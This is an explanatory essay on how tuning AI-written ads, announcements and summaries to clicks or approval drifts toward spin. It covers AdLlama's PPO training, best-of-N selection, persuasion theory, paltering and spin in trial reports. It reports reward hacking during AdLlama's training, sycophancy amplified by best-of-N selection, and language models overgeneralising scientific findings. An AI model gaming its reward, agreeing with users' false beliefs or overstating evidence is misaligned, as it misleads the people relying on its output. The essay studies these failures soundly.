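The team then trained the writing model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO follows the usual RL cycle of writing, scoring and adjusting, but limits how much the model can change in one step. The reward model scores every ad in place of Facebook's users, so nobody sees these practice ads.

For an original ad *x* and a rewrite *y*, training tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

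r(x, y) − β · KL(new model, reference model) − α · length(y)

The first term is the predicted reward, the reward model's score for the rewrite.

The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model, a fixed copy of the model as it was before this training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over possible texts. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write a certain text, that text contributes the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. KL is the average of these contributions over everything the new model writes, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

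The third term subtracts a little for each word or piece of a word, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The number α sets the size of this penalty.

The penalties did not fully prevent strange text. PPO kept raising the score, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which training exploits flaws in the reward model instead of producing better ads. To decide when to stop training, they checked the ads with a small number of human ratings and another reward model trained on different data.

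The objective has no term for accuracy. The KL penalty may help indirectly, since the reference model learned from examples of faithful-sounding edits such as "paraphrase and shorten". But it penalises text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, which may not include false claims in ordinary advertising language.

### The field test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran an experiment with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest an older model trained only to imitate good ads. The test therefore doesn't show how AdLlama compares with human writers.

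Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those with the other model, about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The p-value was 0.0296, so if the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%.

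Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variants, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they created no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions better. But some of the extra clicks may have come from the larger number of variants rather than from better writing, because Meta's delivery system favours the variants that perform best and had more to choose from.

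Neither the article nor its supplement measures whether the ads were accurate. The supplement comes closest when it says that the older model's AI-written training examples had higher "hallucination rates" than the human-written ones. It gives no figures and doesn't say how often AdLlama's own ads contained made-up claims.

Advertisers provided a check, since they had to select each text before it could run and could edit it first. They also had knowledge of their products that the model lacked. But an advertiser who benefits from an exaggeration may be happy to approve it. The researchers suggest that future versions could take into account how likely advertisers are to select a text. This would train the model to write texts that appeal to advertisers as well as the audience, but the training would still not account for whether the texts were true.

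### Offline and live updating

AdLlama learned offline, in a single round of training on a fixed collection of past results. In live updating, often called online RL, each update trains the system on reactions to its own earlier messages. Jiang and colleagues name live updating as a next step because it would let the model adapt to new trends and try kinds of ads that no advertiser had written.

The Alibaba system that Chen and colleagues built is closer to a live feedback loop. It writes new product titles and tests them on real shoppers against the existing human-written ones for about two weeks. When an AI title wins, the researchers train the model on the pair using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the winning title and less likely to produce the losing one, without a separate reward model.

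The team first trained the system on 50,000 pairs, but its titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. Many products had too few views for the results to mean much, so the team gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in clicks. They also ran every test twice in parallel and halved the weight of any pair in which the AI title failed to win both times. Compared with human-written titles, the final system has raised clicks by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% since late 2024.

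Live data can correct some mistakes that offline training misses. AdLlama's repetitive ads scored well with the reward model, but real users would presumably have ignored them, and a live system would then have stopped writing them. Live data would not correct an exaggerated ad that users click on, because the clicks would confirm that it works.

*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that after ordinary training on click data from A/B tests, the share of a model's headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The data came from more than 23,000 tested news headlines, according to a summary by the advertising research body ARF. The paper's remedy is to have language models propose reasons why headlines succeed, such as arousing curiosity, check these against the data, and include the confirmed ones in training. Models trained this way wrote headlines that drew more engagement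 and avoided clickbait, although such headlines can still be inaccurate.

Other ways of retraining on scores include rejection fine-tuning and GRPO, which researchers have used with simulated audiences.

### When nobody reads each variant

Advertisers are handing more of the process to automated systems. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes Meta's suite of automated advertising tools. The advertiser provides a goal, a budget, a country and a set of materials, and the system works out who sees which version, where, and at what price. In June 2026 Meta added tools for testing ads and generating text (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). In October it announced AI agents that create and optimise campaigns, according to Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026).

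One reason to drop human review is the time and money it takes. In the Braze webinar campaign, which had 53,475 combinations, reviewing each one for 30 seconds would have taken a person about 446 hours, or eleven working weeks. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation* (2025) reports that checking AI-written ads by hand was slow and expensive, even though the ads did well. Its solution is an automated evaluator that combines fixed rules with a language model acting as judge and agrees with human reviewers nearly nine times in ten. The evaluator checks ads against marketing principles, so it can check accuracy only if those principles cover accuracy and it has the facts to check against.

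Some people in the industry think that approving each output is the wrong job for a person. Jamie Domenici, the chief marketing officer of the marketing software company Klaviyo, argues this in an opinion piece for AdNews, *Why human-in-the-loop is the wrong way to think about AI marketing* (2026). She compares the marketer to a conductor, who doesn't need to play every instrument. Her company sells such automation, but she has a point about scale, since a person who has to approve thousands of texts probably won't read them carefully.

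A company could instead have someone approve parts such as subject lines, sentences and pictures once, and let the system combine them. This catches false statements but not misleading combinations. In the breach case, a reviewer might separately accept the subject line "What the attackers could read" and the sentence "We encrypted every password". An email that combines them without mentioning the addresses suggests that the attackers could read nothing.

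If the system also writes new text, approving the parts once is no longer enough, because the model may rewrite an approved sentence several times. For example, "One system is still unrepaired" might become "We are finishing repairs to one system", then "Repairs are nearly complete", and then "Repairs are on track". A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might accept every change, although the last version no longer tells customers that a system is unrepaired. The reviewer needs to compare the new wording with the original facts.

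Continuous updating also widens the gap between how fast a system learns about clicks and about harm. Clicks arrive within minutes. If a customer finds out about the unrepaired system after six months, a model that updates daily will have changed about 180 times by then. Even if the company records her complaint, it may have trouble telling which version misled her unless it has kept a copy of everything it sent.

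How easily the company can undo the damage depends on the method. It can withdraw a bad variant, reset a bandit's counts or delete an example from a prompt in minutes. But what a retrained model has learned is spread across its weights, of which AdLlama has about 7 billion, so there is no single entry to delete. The company would have to train the model again or restore a copy saved before the problem began. To choose the right copy, it would need to know when the problem began.

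## Why choosing by approval favours spin

If misleading drafts score slightly better than accurate ones on average, a company that always sends the best-scoring draft will mislead people more often than one that picks at random, even if everyone who works on the messages is honest. When such a company notices that its messages have become misleading and looks for the cause, it may find neither a person who decided to mislead nor a training run that went wrong.

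### Twenty drafts and one winner

Suppose the company in the hypothetical data breach asks a language model for 20 drafts of its announcement. Sixteen stick to the facts, and four overstate them. One of the four tells customers that the company "has secured its systems", although one system is still unrepaired. Nobody asked for overstatement, but a few of 20 drafts are likely to be rosier than the facts. Test readers score how reassuring each draft is, and the company sends out the one with the highest score.

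Suppose also that the scores of plain drafts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. The scores of overstated drafts vary just as much, but their mean is 0.5. This advantage is modest, since if the company compared one draft of each kind, the plain one would still win about 36% of the time.

A company that picked a draft at random would send an overstated one 20% of the time, but a company that picks the top-scoring draft sends one about 39% of the time. Overstated drafts score only slightly higher on average, but this difference matters more among extreme scores than among ordinary ones. The best of 20 drafts usually scores around 2. An overstated draft is about 2.4 times as likely as a plain one to score 2, and about four times as likely to score 3.

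The exact probability that the winner is overstated is

P = ∫ 4 · φ(x − 0.5) · Φ(x − 0.5)³ · Φ(x)¹⁶ dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. For every possible score x, the formula takes the chance that one of the four overstated drafts scores x while the other three and all 16 plain drafts score less, and then adds up these chances.

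Suppose the company does this for many announcements and has the model imitate the winners, by putting them in its prompt or retraining it on them. Since 39% of the winners were overstated, about 8 of every 20 new drafts will be too. When the company runs the same test on these drafts, 64% of the winners are overstated. If the model then imitates those winners, about 13 of every 20 drafts in the third round are overstated, as are 84% of that round's winners.

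This assumes that the model copies the winners' habits in proportion and that readers keep liking overstatement as much as before. The average score rises in every round, so anyone who watches only the score will think the announcements are improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though nobody has tried to game the measure.

### Drafts, advantage and noise

The result depends on how many drafts the company tests and how large an advantage overstatement gives. In every row below, 20% of the drafts are overstated.

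| Overstated drafts | Advantage (standard deviations) | Winners that are overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4 of 20 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 4 of 20 | 1 | 62% |
| 40 of 200 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 400 of 2,000 | 0.5 | 57% |

Testing more drafts makes the winning draft more extreme, which favours overstatement. But doubling overstatement's advantage in approval has a larger effect than testing a hundred times as many drafts.

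How often an overstated draft wins depends on the size of its advantage relative to the spread of the scores. Some of that spread reflects real differences between drafts, and some is noise from testing each draft on a limited number of readers. If it were all noise, using four times as many readers would halve the spread. This would have the same effect as doubling the advantage, so 62% of the winners would be overstated instead of 39%. A more precise test therefore makes the problem worse, because readers really do find the overstated drafts more reassuring and the test detects this more reliably.

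The shape of the noise also matters. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens as the number of candidates grows without limit. They studied how to pick the best of many answers from a language model, but their mathematics applies to any trait that raises a score by a limited amount. If the noise follows a bell curve, the share of winners with the trait approaches 100%. Under Laplace noise, which produces extreme scores more often, the share levels off, at about 34% in the breach example with the same spread. If extreme scores are more common still, the share eventually falls back to the 20% that random choice would give, because the highest scores then depend on luck.

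Gui and colleagues also show that variability can matter more than the average. Suppose overstated drafts were no more reassuring than plain ones on average, but their scores varied more because some delighted readers and others put them off. If the variation followed a bell curve and there were enough drafts, the highest-scoring draft would still almost always be overstated.

### Selection can also favour the truth

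Selection strengthens whatever preference the score already has. If plain drafts had the advantage of 0.5, choosing by score would make overstatement rarer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the change. If *g* is 1 for drafts with some trait and 0 for the rest, picking the best of N drafts changes the share with that trait by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

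Here U is a draft's rank as a fraction, so a draft that beats 95% of the others has U = 0.95. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if drafts with the trait tend to have high values of U^(N−1). With N = 20 drafts, U^(N−1) is 0.5¹⁹, or about two in a million, for a middling draft and 0.83 for a draft at the 99th percentile. The covariance therefore depends almost entirely on how common the trait is among the very highest-ranked drafts.

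Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which predict what people will prefer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When a model answered these questions and the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from a larger set, it agreed with the user's mistake more often. On the remaining questions, picking from more replies made the model more truthful.

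Other research on picking from many answers also gives mixed results. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports that accuracy first rises with the number of candidates and then falls, because errors in the scoring model matter most among the highest scores. In public data on 65 combinations of task and scoring model, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But people build those scoring models to recognise good answers. There is less reason to expect an announcement to be accurate when it is chosen for how reassuring it is.

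### Persuasion without a false statement

A fact check would catch the claim that the company has secured its systems. But a sender can change people's decisions without saying anything false, by choosing which information they get. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible.

The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and she convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If she learns nothing more, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

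The prosecutor can double that figure without lying. He decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, and he must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for 3 in 7 of the innocent. Among 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Clears the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
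| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants whose results point to guilt are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. If the investigation pointed to guilt for even one more innocent person, the probability of guilt would fall below 50% and she would acquit everyone.

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and her beliefs are right on average. She thinks 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are certainly innocent, which averages to the true figure of 30%. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She would get 70 right without it by acquitting everyone, and she still gets 70 right with it because she convicts 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones.

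The argument depends on the judge knowing how the investigation works and on the prosecutor reporting whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. For example, US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals only consider clinical trials that were registered before they started. They also prove that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions from a judge who reasons correctly, so 60% is the highest conviction rate he can achieve.

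### Audiences that do not allow for the selection

The prosecutor can exceed that limit if the judge doesn't know how he selects his evidence. Suppose he investigates each defendant twice, an innocent person's two results are independent, and he reports only one result, choosing one that points to guilt if he has it. Then 67% of innocent defendants will have at least one such result. The judge thinks he investigated only once, so she still believes that a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty when the reported result points to guilt, and she convicts 77 of every 100 defendants. Only 39% of those she convicts are guilty, so she would acquit them all if she knew about the second investigation.

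Every report she received was true, yet her beliefs are now wrong on average. With three attempts, the prosecutor would get 87 convictions.

The customer who reads a tuned announcement is more like this second judge. She sees one message but not the 19 rejected drafts, and she may not know that the company chose it for its effect on people like her. If she knew about the other drafts, she could in principle discount the reassurance she felt. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a similar problem in auctions for oil rights. The winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the oil by most, so bidders who understand this lower their bids.

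*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) compares audiences that do and don't make this allowance. In its basic model, a product has two features and the seller can show the customer only one. If each feature is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, the product is worth 1 on average. A seller who knows both values shows the better feature, which is worth two-thirds on average.

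- An unwary customer assumes that the hidden feature is worth the usual 0.5. On average she values the product at about 1.17, which is too high.
- A wary customer realises that the hidden feature must be worth less than the one she can see, and assumes half its value. Her estimates are right on average.

Hoffmann and colleagues show that, for many common distributions of value, the wary customer learns more from seeing the better feature than from seeing one chosen at random. So choosing what to show people misleads them if they don't allow for it, but not necessarily otherwise.

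The seller has a reason to hide his selection, because customers who think he picks a feature at random will raise their estimates when he shows them the better one. Hoffmann and colleagues find that sellers are always tempted to select secretly. Customers eventually become wary and adjust their estimates, so in some cases sellers would be better off if they could promise not to do it.

### Competition

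A company might send only plain drafts and accept a lower score. Suppose it competes with a rival that has no such rule, each company sends the highest-scoring of its 20 drafts, and customers choose whichever company reassures them more. If four of the rival's drafts are overstated, the careful company loses 58% of the time. If all 20 are, as could happen after several rounds of imitation, it loses about three-quarters of the time. Careful companies will then tend to lose customers or give up their rule, and misleading messages will spread even if no manager prefers them.

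The effect on customers depends on the decision they face. Hoffmann and colleagues show that when equally matched sellers all present their better features to unwary customers, the customers' choices between them don't change, because the overestimates cancel out. But when customers are deciding whether to use any of the sellers at all, nothing cancels the error. The same applies to a customer who must decide whether to watch for scam letters now that attackers have her address.

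Competition can also encourage honesty. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) models a market in which good sellers reveal their quality because they would otherwise get the same price as bad ones. But buyers in this model can verify what sellers tell them. If the careful company could prove that it had repaired every system, it could gain customers by publishing the proof, but it can't gain much by telling them that its announcements are less exaggerated than its rival's.

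### When the drift should stop

The drift depends on overstated drafts scoring higher. It stops if they lose this advantage, and it reverses if plain drafts score higher.

An audience can sometimes check a message before reacting to it. A buyer can weigh a diamond, so a seller gains little by exaggerating its weight. But as Grossman notes, nobody can easily verify a doctor's statement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because it isn't clear what "best" means. Announcements contain similar phrases, such as "we take your security seriously". If readers can check only some claims, tuning a message to their reactions may just replace exaggerated facts with vague praise.

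Customers may also learn later that an announcement was overstated. Grossman points out that a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead customers who have never dealt with him and never will again. If customers come back, the loss from disappointing them can outweigh the gain. Suppose an overstated announcement gains 0.5 points today, but a fraction *q* of customers later learn the truth and their scores fall by *d* points. On average, the overstatement produces a net gain only if *q* × *d* is less than 0.5. If *d* is 5, it produces a net loss once more than one customer in ten finds out. But this affects which draft the company chooses only if the company counts the later loss, which a first-day test doesn't measure.

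A guarantee can bring some of that later cost forward. Grossman considers products, such as cars, whose quality buyers can't verify but whose breakdowns they can. A seller who knows his cars are reliable can promise to pay for breakdowns at little cost, so buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover. The company in the breach case could promise to compensate customers for any further theft, and this promise would cost it more if its systems were still unsafe.

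Rivals can also correct the record. If two sides with opposed interests have the same evidence, every important fact helps one of them, and that side has a reason to reveal it. This works less well for the breach, because only the company knows about the unrepaired system. A rival or journalist who found out would still have to reach the same customers before they acted on the announcement.

### Reading silence as bad news

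People who can't discover a hidden fact may still work out that it is bad. Grossman's example is a seller who knows how many apples are in each of his boxes, which can hold up to 100. He may say nothing, but he can't lie, since buyers can count the apples afterwards.

Suppose a seller says, "There are at least six apples in the box." A careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven the seller would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, the seller does best to give the exact number. This holds even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyers again.

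Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. If readers of the breach announcement reasoned like this, a draft that didn't mention repairs would alarm them more than one that reported a single unrepaired system. Accurate drafts would score best, and the company could safely choose by approval.

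But this requires the buyer to notice that something is missing. Buyers notice when a seller doesn't state the number of apples in a box because they know there must be one. A customer who has never thought about whether companies repair their systems after a breach won't notice that the announcement doesn't mention repairs.

The buyer also needs enough time and attention to take in all the facts. Milgrom shows that if she can take in only a few, the salesman can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer will assume that the others are worse, but she won't learn what they are. If customers read only the first sentence of the announcement, the company can use it to tell them that the passwords were encrypted. Even the most suspicious customers won't learn from that sentence that the attackers took their addresses.

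Finally, people have to infer that silence may mean bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a laboratory game to test whether they do. One player could reveal private information or stay silent, and the other had to act on what they heard. Players tended to reveal good news and hide bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

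How much the senders hid was closely related to how they expected the receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. An automated system doesn't need such expectations, because if test readers don't penalise a missing fact, drafts that leave it out will score well and the system will choose them.

The apple boxes show why feedback matters. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds 50. Sellers with fewer than 50 then leave their boxes unlabelled, so these boxes hold only about 25 on average. If buyers notice this and lower their estimate to 25, sellers with more than 25 apples start labelling their boxes, and the average in the unlabelled ones falls to about 12. Each round roughly halves the estimate, until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is almost empty. But this happens only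 if buyers open the unlabelled boxes and count the apples. A customer who gets one breach announcement from a company, and never learns what it left out, can't learn to be more sceptical in this way.

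## How a message misleads when every sentence passes a fact check

The company in the breach case could check every sentence against its four facts before testing a draft on readers, to keep its announcements from drifting toward spin. But a customer could still combine several true statements and reach a false conclusion that isn't in the text.

### Seven versions of one announcement

An accurate announcement might read: "Attackers stole 40,000 customer records. We had encrypted the passwords but not the addresses. We took 19 days to detect the theft, and we still have one affected system to repair."

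The table shows seven distortions of it, ordered roughly from hardest to easiest to detect. The fourth version assumes the company holds 2 million records in all.

| Form of distortion | Announcement | What a customer may wrongly believe | Would a sentence-by-sentence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving something out | "Attackers took 40,000 customer records. We had encrypted the passwords in them. We detected the theft after 19 days." | The attackers got nothing they could read, and the problem is over | No |
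| Putting the good news first | "We had encrypted every password in the records that attackers took." Advice on choosing passwords follows, and the other facts come in the last paragraph. | Only passwords were at stake, if she stops reading early | No |
| Vague praise | "We take your security extremely seriously and have responded with the greatest care." | The company has dealt with the theft well | No, because there is nothing definite to check |
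| Flattering comparison or denominator | "The attackers did not take 98% of our customer records." | Her own record is probably safe | No, because the percentage is right |
| True statements that imply something false | "After we detected the theft, we repaired affected systems." | The company has repaired all of them | Usually not |
| Certainty beyond the evidence | "Nobody will ever be able to read the stolen passwords." | She has no reason to change her password | Only if the checker compares the wording with the strength of the evidence |
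| Invented detail | "Independent investigators have confirmed that nobody has misused the data." | Her address is safe | Yes, if the checker asks for evidence |

To catch an omission, a checker needs a list of what the announcement must include as well as a list of what is true. The 98% figure raises a different problem if the company writes only to the 40,000 people whose records the attackers took, because 100% of those readers were affected.

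A checker who only looks for contradictions can miss an invented detail. None of the company's four facts is about investigators, so none contradicts an invented claim about them. The checker has to ask what supports each claim. The claim about passwords needs an even closer look. The company did encrypt them, which makes them hard to read but doesn't guarantee that nobody ever will.

US advertising law deals with some of these cases by judging the net impression of a whole advertisement. Experiments can test whether the distortions change what people believe.

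### Paltering in negotiations

Rogers and colleagues tested whether paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, deceives people as effectively as lying. They asked 80 students to sell a piece of land in a face-to-face negotiation. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student negotiated with someone who secretly worked for the researchers and played a buyer planning commercial development. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied or paltered, depending on the group.

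| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A palter, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before" | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter cost sellers about $7 million, and the difference between the losses from paltering and from lying was small enough to be chance. Until the researchers revealed the buyer's plan, sellers in all three groups trusted their buyers about equally. The palter probably worked because people expect an answer to be relevant to the question. A seller who asks about the buyer's plans and hears about the buyer's past will assume the past is a guide to the plans.

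People also find paltering easier to justify. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some could tell the truth or lie, while others could tell the truth or palter by describing how well the car had started in freezing weather. Lying gave them an 80% chance of a $1 bonus and paltering only 60%, yet 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. The average ethics rating was 4.1 out of 7 for the palter and 2.1 for the lie. A manager who would reject a false sentence in an AI-written draft might therefore approve a misleading true one without feeling guilty.

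When 98 pairs negotiated over the land online, buyers told to palter made about $1.6 million more on the deals they closed than buyers told to be honest. But 15% of the palterers' negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% of the honest buyers'. Counting the failed negotiations, both groups made about the same, $10.6 million and $10.5 million. After sellers learned what the buyers had known, they rated the palterers' honesty at 2.8 out of 7, while the palterers had rated their own at 5.0.

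A company announcing a breach may avoid both consequences. Its customers aren't negotiating with it, so no deal can collapse, and most of them will never learn what it left out.

Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other research. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her four co-authors recorded who had collected the data, three say she collected none for the experiments described here, and the fourth doesn't know.

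### Spin in reports of medical trials

Spin is easier to study in reports of medical trials, because researchers can compare what a report claims with what the trial found. A trial has a primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure. A difference between treatments is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

*Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* describes spin in clinical trial reports as stressing a treatment's benefits when the primary outcome was not significant, or distracting readers from that result. The first systematic review, in 2010, found misleading conclusions in more than half of reports with nonsignificant primary outcomes. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* defines spin to include both intentional and unintentional cases, so its definition could apply unchanged to text written by a language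 model.

*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart trials and found several of the seven distortions. In 48% of the reports, the conclusions of the abstract, the short summary at the top, contained spin. In their results sections, 14% of the abstracts focused on a less important outcome that was statistically significant. Another 9% reported that patients had improved since the start of the trial, which patients often do on any treatment, instead of comparing them with the other group.

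*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical case. A trial of 400 breast cancer patients found no significant difference between two treatments in how soon the disease progressed. The data were compatible with anything from a 26% lower to a 14% higher rate of progression under the newer treatment. The published abstract concluded that the newer treatment was "at least as effective" as the other. A version without spin concluded that it was "not more effective" and added two results that the original had left out, including slightly more deaths under the newer treatment (35.4% against 33.5%).

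*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2014) tested whether spin affects experts, using that abstract and 29 others. All came from cancer trials whose primary outcome was not significant. The researchers rewrote each abstract without spin, kept it to nearly the same length and hid the names of the treatments. They randomly gave 300 clinicians one abstract each, half with spin and half without, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

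Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment 3.6 on average, and the others rated it 2.9, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large. The clinicians also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, 4.5 against 5.1. Some may have sensed a problem, but on average they still thought better of the treatment than the others did.

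Spin seems to affect patients more than clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* gave 900 patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies and asked them much the same question. Spin raised their ratings by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for later randomised ones. News stories differ from abstracts, so the comparison with clinicians is rough. But readers of a breach announcement are more like these patients than like cancer specialists.

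These experiments tested several distortions at once, so they can't show which one misleads readers most. A single spun abstract may leave out one result, emphasise another and overstate the conclusion.

### Whether exaggeration brings more coverage

Press offices might exaggerate because they expect it to attract journalists. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, checked this using 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it went further than the research paper in one of three ways:

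- 40% gave readers more direct advice.
- 33% made a stronger claim about cause and effect when the study had found only a correlation.
- 36% of those about animals or cells applied the results to humans more than the paper did.

When a press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. But exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to get into the news. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 and again found no significant increase in news coverage.

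| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with coverage, 2011 (exaggerated / not) | Press releases with coverage, 2014–15 (exaggerated / not) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 59% / 52% | 57% / 45% |
| Cause and effect | 57% / 50% | 57% / 56% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 50% / 43% | 44% / 35% |

These results suggest that press releases don't need hype to get attention, but they don't rule out a modest benefit from it. The exaggerated press releases did slightly better in all six comparisons, and the samples were small. For claims about cause and effect in 2011, the true difference could have been anything from 9 percentage points in favour of restraint to 22 in favour of exaggeration. Press officers may also exaggerate most when a finding is dull, which would hide some of the benefit. In the Netherlands, Schat, Bossema and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases were 1.45 times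 as likely to get coverage, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.04.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested changes in wording on 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For randomly chosen releases, the researchers suggested more cautious claims, or an explicit warning that the study could not prove cause and effect. News outlets covered 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more cautious claims. Coverage was 53% for releases for which they had suggested the warning and 56% for the rest.

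The press offices had already become more cautious on their own, and they rejected some of the suggestions. The main claims matched the evidence in 91% of cases in one group and 82% in the other, a gap too small to give the experiment much chance of detecting an effect. When Adams and colleagues ignored the random groups and compared the press releases as published, those with a statement about causality got more coverage, 66% against 52%. This is only a correlation, but it gives no sign that caution drives journalists away.

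The lack of a clear gain is only partly reassuring for an organisation that tunes its messages. A few hundred press releases are too few to reveal an advantage of two or three percentage points, but a click test with tens of thousands of recipients can detect one, and the system will then exploit it. Journalists also choose stories largely by topic. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which trainee journalists picked stories mainly for the subject's appeal and the audience's size, and neither strong claims nor caveats seemed to matter. A company announcing a breach can't choose a more appealing subject, but it can change how reassured its customers feel, and the medical experiments suggest that spin is an effective way to do so.

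### Summaries that claim more than the original

Language models can overstate findings even when nobody rewards them for persuading anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

- dropping limits on whom it covers, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general
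- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces"
- turning a description into a recommendation.

In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo. A fact checker who checked only whether the trial had favoured the drug would probably accept the sentence.

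The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broader kind of claim absent from the original. The researchers asked for a summary in both conditions, and in one they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
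| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and nobody has established why. An organisation that relies on that instruction should at least test whether it works with its own model.

The researchers compared some of the models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Human writers might have compared less well if the researchers had chosen university press officers, who often exaggerate.

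A claim that goes further than its source isn't always wrong. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" rests on far more than one trial, and readers want to know what a result means for them now. Peters and Chin-Yee measured only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the wider evidence supported the broader claim. They suggest that models may overgeneralize because they are trained on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. If so, overgeneralizing is another result of selecting answers by approval, but their study did not test this.

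The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) ran a different test in *Generics in science communication*, asking 432 people and two later models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate how widely 18 scientific conclusions applied on a five-point scale. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated sweeping statements as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively. The models rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.5.

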